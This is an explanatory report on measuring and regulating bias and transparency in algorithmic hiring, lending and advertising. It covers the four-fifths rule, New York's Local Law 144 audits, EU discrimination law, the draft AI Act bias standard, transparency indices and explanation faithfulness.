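The pymetrics records suggest that the first of these errors is common. The company's models pass the four-fifths rule when selection rates are pooled, but Bommasani and colleagues also tested its 1,746 positions separately, leaving out any where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. That left 772 positions where they could compare Black applicants with the group selected at the highest rate.

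In 136 of the 772 positions tested (17.6%), the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Some of these results must be due to chance, since that many tests will produce a few false alarms. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%. This left 82 positions (10.6%).

The 82 positions received nearly 40,000 applications from Black applicants, 25.9% of all such applications in the data, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have made 11,513 more recommendations. A smaller share of positions, 5.3%, showed adverse impact against Asian applicants, but far more Asian people applied, and the equivalent figure is 29,320 more recommendations.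 Only 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact against White applicants.

Even grouping the positions by occupation hid most of the adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact after the correction.

Pymetrics tries to remove disparities from each model before an employer uses it, and outside researchers funded by the company confirmed that it had done so for seven models. But a good ratio before release did not guarantee a good ratio among real applicants. The most likely explanation is that the people who apply for a particular job differ from the people in the test data, though the study doesn't establish this.

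These results show adverse impact, which alone doesn't establish illegal discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well, and they couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller gap. They also don't know how hiring managers used the recommendations, though they think employers very probably rejected people whom pymetrics didn't recommend. Pymetrics is one vendor with an unusual, game-based method, so the 10.6% figure may not hold for software that reads résumés.

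The same study found a harm that no impact ratio would detect. Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one poor performance can hurt her applications to several employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The people rejected by every model may belong to any race, so comparing selection rates between groups won't identify them.

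Every applicant in the simulation would have been recommended by at least 52 of the 495 models, but few people apply for hundreds of jobs. The researchers also looked at an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would have been if the companies had decided independently, which suggests that sharing one vendor made the difference at pymetrics.

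### What employers published

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers had published under New York City's Local Law 144 between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central list, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants.

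The audits often didn't follow the law's formula. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio exceeded 1, which is impossible under the formula because it divides by the highest selection rate. Different employers' reports on HireVue tools sometimes contained identical figures, so it is hard to tell whether any of the data came from the employer named in the report.

About 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit. The city has set no requirements for such data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function in Python, so the resulting ratios don't measure how the tool treats applicants. Another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

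At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is probably less bad than it sounds, because each audit reports ratios for many groups, some of them tiny, and the law doesn't require a significance test for each ratio. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Auditors have to state how many such people there are, but they leave them out of the ratios and may not guess their race. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how far the missing people could move each result. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* people are missing from the data, the group's true selection rate must lie between

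s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower figure applies if all the missing people belong to this group and the tool rejected them. The upper figure applies if the tool selected them all.

In a hypothetical audit, a hiring tool selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be in group X and 45 of 100 known to be in group Y, so the ratio of Y's selection rate to X's is 0.90. Another 20 applicants didn't state their race. If all 20 belong to Y, X's rate stays at 50%. If the tool rejected all 20, Y's rate is 45 / 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio is 0.75. If it selected them all, Y's rate is 54.2% and the ratio is 1.08. The tool could therefore fall below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80 even though the published ratio is 0.90.

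On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because people who decline to state their race won't all belong to one group. They also tried dividing the people with missing data among groups in the same proportions as the known applicants. In the example, group Y would then receive 10 of the 20 people, and its lowest possible ratio would be 0.82, which passes. Under this milder assumption, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%.

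The 28% is still a worst case, calculated as if the tool rejected every missing member of the group in question. Both percentages include ratios that were already below 0.8 when published. Many of the passing ratios could fall below 0.8 if the missing people were counted, though this doesn't show that the tools discriminate. Auditors could narrow the range with little effort by reporting how often the tool selected people who didn't disclose their race or sex, which the law doesn't require.

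### Employers who published nothing

The low number of audits doesn't mean that most employers broke the law. Each employer decides whether its software "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, and one that decides a recruiter always has the final say can conclude that Local Law 144 doesn't apply and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues, whose earlier search found 13 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, called this "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is ignoring the law, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or doesn't use such a tool.

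Of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' 13 audit reports, 96% were above 0.8. But an employer with a bad ratio has an incentive to decide that its tool falls outside the law, so the published ratios are probably better than those for all the tools in use.

The city has done little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at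 least 17. The post also reports that when the staff tested the city's complaints line, operators sent only 3 of 12 calls to the right place.

The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carries out Local Law 144 audits, so it stands to benefit if employers expect stricter enforcement.

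### Federal law in late 2026

While New York was struggling to enforce its audits, the federal government turned against disparate-impact liability, the legal theory behind them. President Trump issued an executive order against it in 2025. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions to federal agencies, told the EEOC that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the agency interprets them. The Justice Department said the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because an employer could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever its likely intent.

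The opinion proposes a much weaker test. As Mondaq describes it, courts would presume that a selection procedure is related to the job, and an employer would be liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the work. The warehouse with the 40-kilogram requirement would have a reasonable chance of winning under that test, because lifting is at least part of the job.

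Former leaders of the agencies that enforce these laws have replied that the Supreme Court has dealt with this conflict before, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argue that the Court's decisions allow both parts of Title VII to operate together, and that the Justice Department relied heavily on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

The EEOC's decision in December 2026 to rescind the Uniform Guidelines did not end liability for disparate impact under Title VII, as TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* notes. Congress wrote that liability into the statute in 1991, and neither a commission nor a legal opinion from the executive branch can repeal it. However, the EEOC's enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 gives priority to disparate treatment and moves away from disparate impact, according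 to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*. This leaves more disparate impact cases to private plaintiffs and the states. Illinois, for example, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports.

The best-known private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and all of them turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that his disparate-impact claims could go ahead, because Workday might count as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

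The age claim against Workday falls outside both Local Law 144's audits and the four-fifths rule, which covers race, sex and ethnicity. It also raises the pooling problem in court. The applicants' common question is whether Workday's recommendations disadvantage older people, but a ratio calculated across all of Workday's customers could be acceptable while the ratios for many individual jobs are not, or the reverse.

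New York's law is indirectly affected too, because its audits use the race and sex categories from the EEOC's annual workforce report, which the commission has voted to abolish. The city may need to write its own list of categories.

### The case for the ratio

The impact ratio has stayed in use for so long partly because it is easy to calculate. An auditor needs to know only how many people in each group applied and how many the tool selected, and she doesn't need access to the model. Anyone with those counts can repeat the division to check for mistakes.

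Discrimination is harder to study without employers' records. Economists who sent out 83,000 fictitious applications found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names at 7% of the positions they tested, but few regulators could repeat such a study every year. An agency can calculate impact ratios from records that employers already hold and use the ratios to decide where to spend its time.

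Critics of the ratio have also relied on it, at pymetrics and elsewhere. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the weak audits because Local Law 144 required employers to publish them.

The Justice Department's objection has some force against a threshold that carries legal risk, because the quickest way for a worried employer to raise its ratio may be to select people by race, which Title VII also forbids. The objection has much less force against publishing the ratio without a pass mark, as New York does, and almost no force against using the ratio to decide which employers to investigate.

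Most of the faults in the published audits can also be fixed without a better theory of fairness. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to report a ratio for each position. Gerchick and colleagues want a public archive, a standard format, and employers to register an audit with the city before they use a tool. Getting data for independent research is harder. The vendor pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory.

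## Discrimination in European law and the draft bias standard

European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. A court may find discrimination where the gap between two groups is small, or accept a rule that excludes most of one group, because the decision depends on facts that selection rates leave out.

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) uses cases from the EU's Court of Justice to explain the two kinds of discrimination that EU law covers. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. It doesn't require bad intent, and an employer can justify it only on a few grounds listed in the law. Indirect discrimination resembles American disparate impact. It occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage,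 unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

The Court introduced the second kind in *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, a 1986 case about a German department store that gave only full-time workers access to its pension scheme. The scheme's rules didn't mention sex, but the Court reasoned that if far more women than men worked part time, the scheme disadvantaged women, and the store would have to show objective reasons for excluding part-time workers.

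A claimant has to produce enough evidence for the judge to presume discrimination. The burden of proof then moves to the employer or company, which can refute the claim or justify the practice. During the case, judges decide several questions that a software developer would like settled in advance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, call this case-by-case approach "contextual equality". They regard it as a deliberate feature of EU law and, on the whole, a good one.

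### Five questions for the court

A test for discrimination must first identify the disadvantaged group, and which groups EU law protects depends partly on the sector. EU directives protect people from age discrimination at work but not when they apply for a loan, so a fairness toolkit that fails a lending model for its treatment of older people may be flagging treatment the directives allow. Combinations of characteristics are harder still. David Parris, an Irish lecturer, could not get a survivor's pension for his husband because the scheme required members to have formed their partnership before the age of 60, and Ireland didn't recognise same-sex partnerships until he was past that age. The EU Court of Justice held that he could not establish discrimination by age and sexual orientation combined without proving discrimination on one of those grounds alone. By contrast, auditors in New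 York have to report ratios for combined groups such as Black women.

The court also has to choose a comparator, meaning the people in a similar situation who were treated better. Suppose a hospital's software recommends 20 women and 80 men for surgical jobs. If 50 women and 150 men applied, the selection rates are 40% and 53%, and the impact ratio is 0.75. If only 22 of those women and 88 of those men hold the required licence, including everyone recommended, the selection rate among licensed applicants is 91% for both sexes and the ratio is 1.0. With a threshold of 0.8, the same recommendations fail if the court compares all applicants but pass if it compares only those with a licence.

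Judges have also avoided fixing how large a disparity must be to require justification. In *Seymour-Smith*, decided in 1999, two women challenged a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. When the rule began, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice said this gap did not appear considerable, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for long enough. A majority of the House of Lords later decided that this one had persisted and needed a justification, then accepted the government's justification. The rule would have passed the four-fifths test throughout, even though it initially excluded 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men, making women 38% more likely to be excluded. According to Wachter and colleagues, how large a disparity must be also depends on the type of harm, whether it affects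 a minority, and whether it reflects a wider injustice in that country.

Discrimination by an algorithm can also be hard to prove. Claimants can use statistics but don't have to, and many successful cases have relied on common sense, such as the knowledge that a minimum height will exclude more women than men. But a person rejected by an algorithm may not know what rule it applied, who else it assessed or how they fared, and the company may refuse to disclose this to protect its intellectual property. A claimant who can't get this data can't show that a numerical threshold has been crossed. Judges have sometimes dealt with complicated systems by examining each part separately, as in a Hungarian case about public housing policies. Wachter and colleagues doubt that this will work for a machine-learning model whose parts have no separate meaning.

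The last question is whether the practice is justified. In *Kalliri*, a woman challenged a rule that applicants to the Greek police had to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded most women. The Court accepted that an effective police force was a legitimate aim, but pointed out that not all police work requires strength and that the police could test applicants' strength directly. If height had been essential to the job, the same rule could have been lawful with the same effect on women, so the impact ratio cannot distinguish the two situations.

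### Conditional demographic disparity

The flexibility of European discrimination law has led courts in different countries to use contradictory statistical tests and left developers with little guidance. Wachter and colleagues worry that a company could exploit the uncertainty by picking whichever fairness metric makes its system look best. They also think people will find it harder to detect discrimination by intuition as algorithms make more decisions. For example, a worker notices when her colleagues get promoted but can't see which job advertisements a website showed them.

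So the same paper that argues against automating fairness also proposes a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity. It is based on what the authors call the Court's "gold standard", a comparison that looks at both the people who benefit from a rule and the people who lose out. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the protected group's share of the people who received the favourable decision and its share of those who did not.
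2. Divide everyone into strata, or subgroups, by a factor that might legitimately explain the difference.
3. Compare the two shares again within each stratum.

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for promotion, and the employer says that the difference in their results reflects full-time experience.

| | Women promoted | Men promoted | Women's share of those promoted | Women's share of those rejected | Gap |
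|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 20 of 50 | 80 of 150 | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Part-time staff | 30 of 150 | 10 of 50 | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Everyone | 50 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 35.7% | 57.7% | 22 points |

Before staff are split by working hours, women make up 57.7% of the people rejected and only 35.7% of those promoted. After the split, the gap disappears among part-time staff but is 10 points among full-time staff. To get a single figure, an analyst can average the two gaps, weighted by the number of people in each stratum: (200 × 10 + 200 × 0) / 400 = 5 points. Much of the original disparity is therefore associated with working hours. A claimant could investigate the remaining gap, which the employer's explanation doesn't account for.

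Wachter and colleagues offer these figures as evidence for the court, which still has to decide whether the gap is large enough to matter and whether the employer has justified it. They want people to assess cases consistently, but they don't ask judges to interpret the results the same way. If developers built a threshold into their software, they would be making a decision that belongs to the courts. Before a case begins, a regulator could still use the statistic to decide where to investigate, and a company could use it to find problems in its own system.

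The main weakness is the second step. In the example, the 22-point gap shrinks to 5 only if working hours are a legitimate reason to treat people differently. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, the case that established indirect discrimination in EU law, the parties disputed whether they were. Every full-time worker had access to the pension and no part-time worker did, so splitting the staff by working hours would have left no difference between men and women within either stratum, and the statistic would have shown no discrimination.

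Any factor that is itself a result of discrimination can have this effect, including past salary, seniority and an unbroken employment record. A company that chooses the factor could also try twenty and report the one that shrinks the gap most. Splitting people by several factors at once will leave some strata with too few people for their figures to be reliable.

These objections are serious if the company chooses the factor, but much less serious if a judge chooses it after hearing both sides. The claimant can then argue that the gap before the split is the right one to consider. A court could also ask for both figures. In this example, comparing them would show how much of the employer's case depends on working hours.

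### Why the law is not a decision tree

Weerts and colleagues argue more broadly that a developer who asks what value a fairness metric needs for a system to be legal will usually hear some variation of "it depends". Their subtitle is "Why the Law is not a Decision Tree", meaning that the law is not a fixed sequence of questions whose answers lead to a result. Written law can't anticipate every case, and courts change how they interpret it. For example, a list of the Court's tests before 1986 would not have included indirect discrimination.

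The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination also complicates common engineering fixes. Deleting the "sex" column is not enough, because a decision based on something inseparable from sex, such as pregnancy, can still be direct discrimination. A developer might equalise selection rates by setting a lower cut-off score for women. This improves the metric, but it makes sex an explicit basis for decisions about individuals and may therefore be direct discrimination against men, unless an exception applies. Other practices are suspect even though they rely on accurate data. For example, basing new recruits' pay on their previous salaries tends to carry the existing gender pay gap into their new jobs.

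Parts of the law resemble a decision tree. Whether the directives protect a characteristic in a particular sector is often a yes-or-no question that software could check. Questions such as whether a practice is necessary do not fit a decision tree, because the answer depends on the available alternatives and how much harm the practice does. A developer can still document those alternatives, which would be more useful to a court than an unexplained fairness score.

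### Facebook's job advertisements

Two recent decisions show how statistics can start a European discrimination case without settling it. In 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness placed advertisements for real jobs on Facebook in several countries, without asking Facebook to target either sex, and recorded who saw them. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men saw 90.9% of the advertisements for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of those for stereotypically female jobs, such as preschool teacher.

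On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, had indirectly discriminated by sex. Meta acknowledged that its algorithm could use data about gender and failed to rebut the presumption of discrimination. The algorithm also learns from users' clicks, so it can reinforce stereotypes in their behaviour. Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reported the Institute's view that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm.

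France's equalities regulator, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. The French results were even more lopsided. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women only 6% of the time. The regulator recommended that Meta make its job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave it three months to respond. Meta rejected the ruling, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. It said its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in an advertisement, just as a sports brand would advertise in a sports magazine and not a gardening one. Neither the French regulator's recommendations nor the Dutch Institute's rulings are binding.

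Almost any threshold would have caught gaps this large. If Facebook had equal numbers of male and female users, the impact ratio for women seeing the mechanic advertisement would be 6 / 94, or about 0.06. The figures were enough to make Meta explain itself, but not to show whether its explanation was good. Meta was in effect proposing to compare interested users instead of all users. If 6% of the people interested in becoming mechanics were women, the gap would vanish on that comparison.

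The magazine analogy is weaker than it looks because people choose to buy a sports magazine, whereas Facebook infers their interests from data that may include their gender and other people's clicks. A woman also can't show interest in a job advertisement that she never sees. Meta is right that showing every advertisement to equal numbers of men and women would waste some on people who would never apply. But the decisions did not require an equal split, and they didn't specify what other split would be acceptable.

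Both bodies called the practice indirect discrimination, but that classification is open to question too. Weerts and colleagues explain that explicitly basing a decision on a protected characteristic is direct discrimination, so a claimant could argue that Facebook's algorithm discriminates directly if it relies on users' gender. If that argument succeeded, Meta would have far fewer grounds for justifying the practice.

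### What the AI Act leaves to standards

The EU AI Act does not define fairness. *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises a paper that compares how four EU laws use the word. In the GDPR, fairness applies to how organisations process personal data, not how an AI system treats people, and its meaning is still contested. In the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, it mostly refers to fair markets. The Digital Services Act, another law on platforms, never applies the term to an algorithm. The AI Act mentions fairness in its introductory recitals but imposes no fairness requirement. Lawmakers dropped the European Parliament's proposed general principle of fairness from the final text.

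Article 10 of the AI Act imposes a duty to examine the data behind high-risk systems for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and to take suitable measures against it. It doesn't specify a metric or an acceptable level of bias. Davis and Schwemer expect that if fairness gains any practical meaning under the Act, much of it will come from harmonised standards.

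Harmonised standards are technical documents that the European Commission requests from private standards organisations, in this case CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products following it meet the legal requirements the standard covers, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. A company may prove compliance in another way, but in practice following the standard can be the only realistic option. The Court of Justice has therefore held that harmonised standards "form part of EU law", according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened an inquiry into how the AI standards are written.

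The first standard for the AI Act, on quality management, was cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. The one on bias is still a draft. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported that, because the standards were delayed, the Commission proposed in 2025 that companies should follow the rules for high-risk systems only once the standards and other support were ready. Those rules had been due to apply from August 2026. The checks required of deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, now begin on 2 December 2027, according to Rijo (2026) in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*.

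### The draft standard on bias

The draft, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano reports that it acknowledges that a system can't optimise every bias metric at once. It leaves the choice to the provider, who has to:

- identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights
- choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice
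- fix the tolerances, meaning how much error is acceptable, before testing
- record all this in a "bias profile" that forms part of the system's technical documentation

The Charter's list is longer than the one in the directives. It includes property and social origin, for example, so a provider would have to consider disadvantages that a claimant could not challenge under the directives.

Setting the tolerances before testing guards against a provider seeing a seven-point gap between groups and then deciding that eight points is acceptable, which would make the test pointless. The draft also requires the provider to show that a system is acceptable, so an untested system can't pass by default.

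The result still depends heavily on the choice of metric. The hiring tool described earlier made errors at the same rate in both groups, but its recommendations were right 92.3% of the time for group A and 77.4% for group B. A provider that chose equal opportunity would report a gap of zero. If it chose predictive parity with a tolerance of five points, the tool would fail, with a gap of 14.9 points. The provider would have to justify its choice, but a competent provider could write a credible justification for either metric.

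The official summary in the German standards body's catalogue, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the draft as covering bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged against their own specification of what the system should do. Because the summary uses the word "includes", the standard may also cover other kinds of bias. But the wording fits oddly with discrimination law, which applies whether or not the company wanted the disparity. Meta, for example, did not consider the audience for its job advertisements a fault. The related draft on risk management similarly lets providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, according to CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

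Napolitano objects that the people affected won't see these choices, because the bias profile goes to the authorities but not to the public. A rejected applicant can't find out which metric the provider chose or how much disparity it was prepared to accept. Most providers of high-risk systems for employment, credit, education and welfare also assess their own compliance, without an outside audit. Facebook's case became known only because an outside organisation ran its own tests.

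Perhaps the most serious gap in the draft is that it requires testing of the data and the system's outputs but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes. Testing outputs alone would have missed the disparity in Kentucky, which came from how judges used the risk scores. Providers often can't see what their customers do with a recommendation, which is a reason to make deployers share the results rather than leave outcomes untested.

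Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that the committee drafting the standards did not publish its members' names, the interests they represented or its minutes, and that large technology companies dominated it. The Commission replied that the number of experts from civil society was exceptionally high. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still called for more openness.

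Public comments may also come too late to change the first version. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up work on AI standards. If national members approve a draft at the comment stage and CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote, the two organisations will deal with the comments in the next version. By then, companies could have built their compliance systems around the first version.

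There is still a good case for the draft's approach. A single compulsory metric would contradict European discrimination law, in which the right comparison depends on the circumstances, and would probably be wrong for many systems. Under the draft, a provider at least has to write down its choice and its reasons before it knows the result. A regulator can then compare the profiles of several hiring tools and ask why one provider tolerates twice the disparity that another does. The published audits in New York rarely contained similar information, because the law there fixed the formula and required no justification.

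A bias profile also doesn't protect a company from a discrimination claim. Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but a court hearing a case under the equality directives can still reject the provider's metric, comparator or justification. The profile might help the claimant by showing which disparities the provider knew about and decided to accept, if she can get hold of it. Publishing a short version would make that easier and would be little extra work for providers, who have to write the full one anyway.

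## Transparency: disclosure, explanation and understanding

Even if providers published short versions of their bias profiles, a rejected applicant would still have to make sense of them. People use the word "transparency" for three things that don't always go together:

- disclosure, where an organisation releases information about a system
- explanation, where it gives reasons for a particular decision
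- understanding, where a person knows enough to act, for example by correcting an error, challenging the decision or doing better next time

Most transparency metrics measure disclosure or explanation, because an auditor can score a document without asking anyone what they learned from it.

### A loan refusal

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a formula and lends to anyone who reaches 60. A woman applies and scores 54. The lender has published a long document that lists every input, describes the data behind the formula and reports its error rates. It also sends her a letter with the main reason for the refusal: "Your card use is too high."

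The letter is true. The formula takes off half a point for every percentage point of her total credit limit that she is using. She owes £1,800 on a card with a £3,000 limit and never uses her second card, which has a £2,000 limit, so she is using 36% of her total limit. The average applicant uses 18%, so she loses 9 more points than the average applicant for her card use.

She thinks the letter means she has too many cards, so she closes the unused one. Her total limit falls to £3,000, her usage rises to 60% and her score drops to 42. If she had paid off £600 instead, her usage would have fallen to 24% and her score would have reached 60.

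This lender would score well on a disclosure checklist, and a test of the explanation would confirm that the letter named an important factor. Neither measure would show that she acted on the letter as she understood it and made her position worse.

### Counting disclosures

The best-known disclosure score covers companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe its third and latest edition. The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, which its designers call indicators, and each is worth one point:

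- 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy.
- 30 concern the model and its release, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company tested them.
- 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

Two researchers independently scored each company on every question. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by nearly ten points on average.

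IBM scored highest, with 95, followed by Writer (72), AI21 Labs (66), Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) and Mistral (18). Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024.

That fall is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit their own reports also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the Index. Reports that the researchers compiled themselves scored about half as much as the companies' own, partly because outsiders can't find unpublished information. The individual answers are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named the company that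 supplied its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on.

The total also gives equal weight to all disclosures. Every company earned a point for publishing its terms of use, which counts as much as a point for revealing what the model cost to build. Developers can earn some points without providing the information in question. For example, a developer that rents its computers can earn the point for energy use by stating that it doesn't have the figure and naming the company that does. This rule is sensible because outsiders learn whom to ask, but the score doesn't distinguish that answer from an actual figure.

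A disclosure can also be complete and still mean little to most readers. IBM reported the results of its risk tests as a list of numbers, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information, with a note that high scores are good. A specialist could look up the test, but most other people would not know whether 0.87 is good enough.

A vendor can complete a form with open-ended questions and still disclose little. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 forms that AI vendors filled in for the GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies. The form has 23 questions, and the coalition mainly checks whether vendors have answered them all. Vendors generally gave relevant answers, and 16 of the 39 forms got top marks for explaining what the product is for. But 21 forms contained no performance results, and 22 got the lowest mark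 for describing training data. One vendor wrote that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images" and gave no further details. Many vendors treated the form as advertising, which is understandable because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry for buyers.

### Scoring explanations

The lender's formula is simple enough to explain directly. Many models are too complex for that, so engineers use separate methods, such as SHAP and LIME, to estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. They then judge the explanation by its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what determines the model's output.

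*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to measure whether an explanation is correct. In a perturbation test, engineers change the inputs in the order the explanation ranks them and check whether higher-ranked inputs change the prediction more. Resetting the woman's card use to the average would add 9 points to her score. The formula also gives 2 points for each year of credit history, and she has three years to the average applicant's five, so resetting her history would add only 4. An explanation that ranks card use above credit history therefore passes. In a localisation test, engineers create artificial data in which they know which part matters, then measure how much of that part the explanation highlights. The two kinds of test can disagree about the same explanation.

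Explanation methods also disagree. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites median correlations below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings) between the rankings from methods widely treated as interchangeable.

However, the same paper points out that many of these methods calculate different things, so their results need not agree. In the loan example, suppose a second method compares the woman with the average successful applicant, who uses 16% of the limit and has nine years of credit history. She now loses 10 points for her card use and 12 for her short history, so history becomes the main reason for the refusal. Both explanations are accurate, and each would pass a perturbation test that used its own comparison,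 so somebody has to decide which comparison is more useful to her.

When methods do agree, *XALIGN* (2026) treats the agreement as evidence that the explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, though agreement doesn't prove the explanation correct. Even with a single method, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that explanations can differ between models that make the same predictions. A lender could therefore replace its model and start giving applicants different reasons without changing any decisions.

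### Do faithful explanations help people?

Baer and colleagues tested this on 200 people. A simulated AI sorted wavy lines into two classes, depending on whether a short stretch of each line contained a peak or a dip. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that mattered, but for some participants the researchers moved the highlight partly out of place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions in 20 more rounds without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

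| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Average correct predictions | People who could describe the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness mattered, since people with the two least accurate heatmaps did little better than guessing. But improving the heatmap from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, so a developer could raise a faithfulness score by 15 points without meaningfully helping people. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with a perfect heatmap, most people couldn't describe the pattern.

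The task was artificial, and some of the lines may have been ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule, so the percentages won't apply to loan letters. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) found that automatic scores for explanations correlated poorly with how well people and an AI classified images together. In telling dog breeds apart, teams who saw the explanations did worse than the AI alone.

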